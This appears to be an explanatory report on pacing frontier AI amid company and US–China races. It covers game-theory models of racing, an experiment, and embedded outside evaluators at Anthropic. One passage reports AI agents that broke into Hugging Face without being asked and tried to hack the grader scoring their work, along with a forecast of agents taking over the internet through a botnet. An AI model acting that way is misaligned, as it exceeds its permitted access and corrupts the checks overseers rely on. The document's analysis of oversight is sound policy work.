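# Controlling the Pace of Frontier AI During a Development Race: Principles and Political Conditions

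## What it means to control the pace of AI during a race

In AI policy, pacing means deliberately delaying AI of a given capability, without necessarily stopping development. Until 2026 it was mostly a concern of outside critics. That year more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies, and then some of their chief executives, publicly supported being able to slow down. The difficulty is that a company or country that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival.

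### The basic terms

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, including models that their makers have not released. The companies that train it are called frontier developers. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the United States. Models from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI are some way behind theirs.

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. It is measured in chip-hours or in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and drafts policy, describes three main ways a developer can use compute: running finished models for paying customers (inference), safety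 research, and capabilities research, which includes the experiments, data generation and training that make models more capable. More compute for customers leaves less for building the next model, which is why many pacing proposals start with how developers divide their compute. The border between safety and capabilities research is blurry, and the group expects most research to be a mixture.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before the public can use it. It matters for pacing because developers use their newest models internally to help build the next ones, and a rule that covers only public releases does not restrict that use.

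That help is the beginning of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes this as a range and objects to the common habit of talking as if a company either does it or doesn't, in a passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. At one end are tasks that AI companies have given their models for years, such as speeding up the mathematics on their chips or writing code to filter data. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds its own successor, and no human takes part or understands what is happening. Amodei writes that AI cannot yet do this, that it may be able to soon, and that any company would be ill-advised to try.

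*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) makes a coarser distinction between weak recursion, where AI only assists research, and strong recursion, the runaway case. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks even weak recursion could move faster than institutions can respond, because legislating gets hard once passing a bill takes longer than a generation of models lasts. Anyone designing limits therefore has to decide how much recursion to allow, rather than simply forbid "recursive self-improvement".

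### What makes it a race

In a development race, each developer or state gains from being ahead, which presses all of them to move faster than they otherwise would. Two such races are under way, one among companies for customers and investors and one among states for power. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a total market worth $30 trillion. In the race among states, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

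The gap between the two countries is small. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (Wang, 2026) put American developers six to nine months ahead of Chinese developers in November, with roughly seven times as much compute. Anthropic likewise describes the Chinese labs as "not far behind" on model intelligence, despite a substantial American lead in compute. When Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) described the company as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

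*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because slowing any further would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Wang estimates that lead at six to nine months. Bauschard doubts that a single number is enough to set this limit. The United States could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories and hospitals, and a lead in one is little evidence of a lead in the other. Wang's estimate is best read as a rough measure of the gap between American and Chinese models, which is a poor guide to the overall gap between the countries.

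### Pausing, pacing and safety regulation

Three different policies go by the name of "slowing AI down", and much of the public quarrel comes from mixing them up.

A pause is a temporary halt to making frontier models more capable. Customers could go on using the models that already exist.

Pacing is broader than pausing. The AI Futures Project defines it as controlling when developers build AIs beyond a set level of capability, whether in one country or internationally. Leicht describes it as choosing the speed of development, going faster when security and resilience look adequate and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. A pause is therefore the extreme case of pacing. For example, one AI Futures Project proposal would require developers to use at least a set share of their compute to serve outside customers. A 70 percent minimum would leave some compute for capabilities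 research, but a 100 percent minimum would leave none for training and so amount to a pause.

Safety regulation, the third policy, need not affect speed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as the past year's two most discussed examples, and one duty it lists is to disclose the document that sets out what a company's models may and may not do. A developer can publish such a document and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. Conversely, a rule that new models must sit idle for some months before they help with research would slow everyone down without any assessment of whether the models were safe. Leicht concludes that a person can consistently want either policy without the other. An opponent of safety rules might favour pacing because it gives society time to adapt and so makes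 a later crackdown less likely.

People blur this distinction. Amodei says pacing means that companies take adequate time to align their models (make them reliably do what their developers intend) and safeguard them, and that outsiders confirm this. He says it does not mean halting training or technical progress. His definition is close to a safety standard with a delay attached, whereas the AI Futures Project's definition concerns dates and capability levels. People who endorse "pacing" may therefore want quite different laws, and Leicht complains that nobody yet knows what the word would mean in practice.

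Leicht sorts the mechanisms for controlling the pace of AI into three kinds. Input limits slow development by restricting its resources, above all compute. Safety gates let a developer continue only after it has met a safety standard. Speed limits cap the rate of progress. Leicht thinks a lasting scheme would combine all three in sequence.

### From the 2023 letter to Amodei's essay

The first prominent call to slow down was for a pause, which the leading developers did not adopt. In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including Elon Musk, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

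Three years later, the pressure came from inside the companies. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published a report on its progress toward recursive self-improvement, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called arguably the most important development of an eventful month for the company. On July 28, employees of the frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They made the narrow request that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

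The statement had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out and later 1,171. Besides Amodei, the signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon; and several of Anthropic's founders. Alina Maria Stan reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. The statement drew such broad support partly because it is modest. Stan stresses that the signatories want the option to stop or slow down later, and are not calling for either now. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that the world must coordinate to slow. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily,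 before the government got involved.

On September 12, shortly after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, Amodei went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, and defended having thought otherwise in 2023 on the grounds that researchers could have done little with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so there was little in them to study. Amodei compares it to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the faults that researchers need to understand, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the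 danger.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. According to the essay, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other development was an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a widely used repository of open-source AI. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it, and the attacks had nothing to do with their assigned task. The agents also tried to hack the system grading their work.

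The damage was small, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same disposition might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast, which the incident can't confirm. Amodei also acknowledges similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The essay proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

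1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to that of an employee, a permanent place in the company. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei's precedent is the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that the evaluators may publish their findings without its editorial control.
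2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of such coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Beatrice Nolan gives a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as an example of where they might start.

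Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and that step makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow development. In November, Amodei added five principles for legislation and delayed Anthropic's next model.

Rivals reacted warmly. Musk posted "Dario is right", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company was considering slowing development, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Dave Karpf questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. In early November, however, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

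### The main positions

Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. Lifland expects that getting the risk very low will take many years, far longer than the American lead would allow.

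Others, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, put the international agreement first and don't ask for an immediate halt. In a passage quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", hopes for voluntary slowdowns in the meantime, and wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. Several groups have already drafted treaties.

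In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable" and would start with domestic law and the companies' own commitments, while the United States pursues talks with China and keeps its export controls. Leicht expects that Congress and the executive branch could soon be willing to act, with or without a deal with China. Even the AI Futures Project, in proposals published a week after the employees' statement, acknowledged that it might make sense to introduce domestic rules before a treaty.

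The last camp, which includes the top of the US government, would not slow down at all. Bessent said in September that if China pulled away on AI "then nothing else would matter", and President Trump has issued similar warnings, aimed largely at people who want to slow AI or rein in data centres (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*). In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump against Amodei. Amodei and Bessent agree that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and the September essay cites Bessent on the point, but they disagree about whether the United States can safely give up part of its own lead for the sake of caution.

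## How a race pushes developers to take risks

A developer's ability to slow down depends on how much pressure it faces from rivals. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI, and they rated competition between developers or states among the five most severe. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm (more than a million deaths, for example, or more than $100 billion in losses) by late 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. The survey shows that experts worry about the race, but it doesn't explain how the pressure works or what would relieve it.

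People who run AI companies say they feel this pressure. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether a pause would be right if every competitor paused too. "I think so," Hassabis replied. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

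Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is the natural tool for this problem. Its models are far simpler than the AI industry, so they are mainly useful for identifying which facts about a race determine whether restraint can last.

### When each team chooses once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

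A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum skill level µ, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds at most one point to a team's score, which makes little difference when µ is 10. When µ is close to 0, scores depend almost entirely on how many precautions teams drop.

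Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also runs an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en.

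They solved two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which every team knows everybody's. With µ set at 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

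Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams are always safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. When all capabilities are known to everyone, the leading team keeps a safety level equal to its margin over the runner-up divided by the enmity, e, so a leader with a rival just behind drops nearly all precautions. But as the bottom row of the table shows, when enmity and µ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

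Each team in the model makes a single choice and cannot react to the others' choices, so no team can offer to slow down if the others do. This is a reason for caution in using the result to argue against outside monitoring of the companies.

### When firms can respond to each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) presents a newer model that allows such offers. In it, two firms can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest a firm can go), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1.

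While the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once it goes above, both firms face the same hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm earns profit at the rate

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

Here α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when they advance together. The firms discount future profit at a rate r, which must be larger than α − β for total discounted profit to be finite.

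Racing means moving at speed 1 whatever happens. Pacing, which has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in the debate, means that two firms level with the safety threshold both move at speed g, the rate at which safety improves. The full pacing strategy also covers cases where one firm is ahead: the firm behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses whether to wait for it.

In a simple case, both firms start level with safety, the starting profit is 1, and the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is above the threshold.

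If both race, each has capability t after time t, so its profit has grown to e^((α−β)t). Discounting multiplies this by e^(−rt), and the chance that no disaster has happened yet multiplies it by e^(−λt). Adding up over all future time gives

value of joint racing = ∫ e^(−(r−α+β+λ)t) dt = 1/(r − α + β + λ).

If both pace, each has capability gt and there is no hazard, so

value of joint pacing = ∫ e^(−(r−g(α−β))t) dt = 1/(r − g(α−β)).

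Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger than racing's, which simplifies to λ ≥ (1−g)(α−β). Here λ is the danger the firms avoid by pacing, and (1−g)(α−β) is the profit growth they give up by slowing from 1 to g.

Now let α − β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and r = 0.25, all per year. Joint pacing is worth 1/0.15, or 6.67 years of starting profit. With a hazard of 0.05, joint racing is worth 1/0.10 = 10, so both firms do better by racing. With a hazard of 0.2, racing is worth only 1/0.25 = 4. Racing and pacing are worth the same at a hazard of 0.1, roughly a 10 percent chance of disaster each year. Two profit-seeking firms would therefore prefer racing until the risk was this large, even if they trusted each other completely.

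This compares what the firms earn when both do the same thing. It is not a test of equilibrium, because it leaves out what one firm could gain by breaking ranks. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

- With a hazard below (1−g)(α−β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. A firm that races earns at least the joint-racing payoff whatever its rival does, and here that beats pacing.
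- With a hazard between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- With a hazard above (1−g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. A firm with a small lead now gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never slows.

The upper boundary depends on α, while the joint payoffs depend only on α − β. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the boundary is 0.25, and a hazard of 0.2 falls in the middle region. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the boundary drops to 0.15, and the same hazard is high enough to rule out racing. But the joint payoffs are 6.67 and 4 in both cases. This is because when both firms slow down, each avoids some of the damage that its rival's progress would have done. A firm that slows alone doesn't avoid any of that damage, so β, the harm from a rival's progress, directly measures how much harder it is to slow alone than together.

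People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, disputes the label, and the three regions give some reason to agree. In the middle region, the firms have a coordination problem, because each would hold back if it were confident that the other would. They need assurance about each other, which an agreement with good monitoring could supply. In the lowest region, the firms are not trapped, since both earn more by racing, while everyone else bears the risk without compensation. These firms would not want to sign an agreement, so the law would have to change their payoffs.

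Even in the middle region, a firm cannot bring about pacing just by slowing down first. In one example, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the beginning. The loss is only about 1.5 percent, but that is enough to make a profit-maximizing firm refuse to slow down first.

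If safety starts too far behind the leader's capability, the leader would lose so much by waiting for it to catch up that it races forever, even under the pacing strategy. Amodei argued in September that safety research needs time to catch up, which would mean the gap is already too large at today's companies.

Faster safety research helps in this model. In the example with α = 0.5, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two boundaries from 0.10 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.10. Pacing then becomes possible at a hazard of 0.05, where only racing was possible before. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g gets to 1.

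### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the analysis so far, each firm knows exactly how capable its rival is. Real developers know far less, because their rivals deploy new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that a new model stays hidden for a fixed time L before public deployment.

Secrecy makes cheating more attractive. If a firm goes at speed 1 while its rival keeps to speed g, it builds up a lead of (1−g)L, where L is the lag before the rival notices. The rival may then start to race too, but the cheat keeps its lead and earns more from it until disaster strikes. In the lowest range of hazards, firms cannot sustain pacing even if they detect cheating quickly, while at high enough hazards they can sustain it however long detection takes. In between, they can sustain it only if the lag is no longer than a threshold, L*.

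In the worked example, the longest lag at which pacing still beats cheating depends heavily on the hazard. With α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and a hazard of 0.2, cheating is worth 10 − 6e^(−0.1L), where L is the number of years before the rival responds. With no lag, the rival responds at once and cheating is worth 4, the same as joint racing. The value rises with L and overtakes the 6.67 from pacing when L is about 5.9 years. At a hazard of 0.12, the longest tolerable lag is only about 11 months. Pacing is then barely better than racing, so even a small secret lead makes cheating the better choice.

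The exact figures are not reliable, partly because a hidden model in this version earns nothing and endangers nobody until it is deployed. In reality, a secret lead could grow through recursive self-improvement. Hidden models can also cause harm, which would make cheating riskier for the cheat. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The figures are less believable than the basic result, which is that the longer a company can hide its progress, the harder it is for its rivals to hold back. Embedded evaluators could shorten the time that progress stays hidden.

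Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, from July, is less reassuring about transparency. In its model, a firm runs at full speed until it stops, and it can never start again. If news of a stop travels slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news rules these out, but each firm still prefers to stop second. The economists then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, but two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever when trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because a firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Only very fast detection reliably solves this problem.

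The 2013 result that information is dangerous concerns a different kind of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how close their rivals are, which gives them a reason to hurry if a rival is close, and then make one choice that rivals cannot respond to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival is still holding back and can make their own restraint depend on it, so knowing that the rival has kept its side of a bargain gives them a reason to keep theirs. In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since proof that a company has kept to a certain pace also shows roughly where it stands.

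*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes a lab that finds verifiable evidence that its model is dangerous and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders patch their systems. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the warning also gives a rival some evidence that it is falling behind, and the rival may speed up even if it fully believes the warning. Labs with a valuable lead therefore keep quiet more often. If a lab's only reason to speak is to prevent a shared accident, a voluntary warning still lowers the risk on balance, but this may not hold if labs are paid to report. Adding a confidential channel reduces the acceleration that each public warning provokes.

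Ding's real-world example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. No public evidence establishes whether OpenAI changed its release schedule in response. The evidence of a reaction is better in mathematics, where OpenAI says it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

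### Paying people to race

All these models assume that firms calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put paid volunteers in the firms' position. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs.

Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round both chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also paid better on the spot:

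| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You play Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| You play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest by the end won 100 units, worth £2, which was much more than a single round paid. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

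Participants played Unsafe in 64.0 percent of rounds when the maximum risk of losing everything was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60, and 56.4 percent when it was 90. The last group chose Unsafe in most rounds even though a winner who had always played it would lose everything nine times in ten. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90 percent group would play more safely than the 60 percent group, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

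The more interesting results come from analyses they devised afterwards, which deserve less confidence. In their main regressions, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were between 1.8 and 2.4 times as high if their opponent had just done so. But in the preregistered analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

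The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker still. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). In a version that left out the player's first-round choice, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead was instead associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Players who are behind plausibly take more risks, but this experiment does not establish that.

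The experiment had no comparison group without competition, since every participant had a rival and a prize, and only the size of the setback varied. The setback also fell only on the winner, whereas in the AI race one company's mistake could harm everybody. The participants were online volunteers playing for a few pounds, and unlike a company's managers, they had no boards, investors or regulators to answer to. The results make it plausible that recklessness spreads from one competitor to another, but they cannot show how large that effect is among real firms.

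Using AI models as players doesn't solve this problem. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the game to seven language models and added versions with three to five players. They found that the effect of adding competitors differed from model to model. Some models could state the rules correctly and still lose track of the state of the race, and rewording the same game could change their choices. Results like these are a poor guide to what a company would do.

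### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

A developer may race because it wants profit sooner, because others would bear most of the harm from an accident, or because the first to arrive wins the market. Each reason calls for a different remedy, so it helps to know how much each one matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate them using a model with three labs. The model covers the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

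Gan asks how large a cut in the cumulative hazard a lab would require to accept one more month of delay. If a single rule bound all the labs, they would accept the delay for a cut of 0.25 percentage points, enough to cover the cost of getting their money later. A lab deciding for itself counts only a third of the hazard that its speed creates, so it requires a cut three times as large, which adds 0.50 points. Competition for the market adds another 7.5 points, because a month's head start improves the lab's odds of winning. The total is about 8.3 points, 33 times the figure under a common rule.

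In this scenario, the racing labs get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the rule that maximizes their own joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. That rule is close to a pause, since it leaves only 0.06 percent of compute for capabilities research. A milder rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent.

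Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capabilities research, then sets the strength of the contest at 7.5 because that value would make them do so. The figure is therefore not a measurement of the labs' motives. The contest accounts for whatever the other two motives can't explain. The 75 percent is also an input, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

How much of the danger the contest causes depends heavily on which of the labs' two motives is removed first, because the motives multiply each other. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab already has to count all the hazard it creates, removing the contest closes only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, these figures fall to 69, 20 and 44 percent. Either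 way, a big prize for arriving first makes a race much worse, and a market in which customers can easily switch to a later model would ease it. With a contest half as decisive, the labs take 29 months and the risk falls to 49 percent.

In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and they would all slow to the coordinated pace on their own. But real open-source releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too.

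### From two players to a whole industry

Most of these models have two players, fewer than the real race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends its two-player model as a representation of the United States and China, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may turn the race into one with many players.

Adding competitors mostly increases the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and above a critical number the firms race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Mergers would therefore reduce the danger in these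 models, though antitrust law exists partly to prevent them.

It is less clear how more competitors affect voluntary restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's July paper, firms that observe each other perfectly limit how far they push the technology. The same reasoning applies to any number of firms, because each one that stops can count on the rest to see it and stop too. But this requires every rival to follow. If each of five rivals were 90 percent likely to follow, independently of the others, the chance that all five would do so would be only 59 percent.

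Gan's model gives a more pessimistic result. When one of the three labs slows to the coordinated pace, the other two reduce the share of compute they use for research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the industry gets 27 percent of the safety benefit that a common rule would bring. Each lab in the model chooses a fixed research share, so none can promise to slow down for as long as the others do. The 27 percent is therefore best read as the benefit of unconditional restraint, and a company that made its restraint conditional on that of its rivals might achieve more.

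Other simplifications in Fudenberg and Koh's model probably matter as much as the number of players. The safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, but a real company that slowed its capabilities research could move people and compute to safety work. The firms in the model also care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that executives who also cared about the deaths would hold back sooner.

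The least realistic assumption may be that all the firms know the hazard and agree on it. In the worked example, a company that puts the hazard at 0.05 prefers to race and one that puts it at 0.2 prefers to pace, so they would disagree about whether there was a problem to solve. Outsiders can't observe the hazard either, and they can only estimate how much a rival's progress harms a company. But somebody with access to the company could work out the lag between building a model and letting others see it by looking up the dates.

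## Finding out what developers are doing

Nobody can enforce a limit on work that only the company doing it can see. Rivals need to see the work too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, over some range of danger, each firm keeps to a slower pace only if it would notice soon enough that the other had cheated.

Outsiders can find out what a developer is doing by placing evaluators inside the company or by checking its use of compute. Embedded evaluators began work inside Anthropic in the second half of 2026. Verified compute disclosures, in which a company regularly reports how it uses its compute and an independent auditor checks the report, are still a proposal.

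### What employee-like access covers

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, which tells them little about how the company trained it or about models the company uses only internally. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators with access like an employee's can also watch models take shape in training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk directly to staff.

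Talking to people may matter more to auditors than reading files. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role that has no counterpart.

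Nolan reported that the access Amodei promised evaluators in September 2026 matches that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The evaluators have a right to publish, but Anthropic may redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. It may not remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects the company to decide what to redact on commercial and political grounds.

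Anthropic began acting on the promise six days after the essay, when it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic was also working with another evaluator, SecureBio, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and a workspace.

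### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

METR's first large study from inside Anthropic came out on November 5. METR took no payment for it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the study for eleven weeks from August 12, using about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

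The evaluators wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their main measurement, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The evaluators guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

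This range is wide for a quantity so central to pacing, and inside access did not narrow it much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure.

Readers cannot weigh that evidence themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

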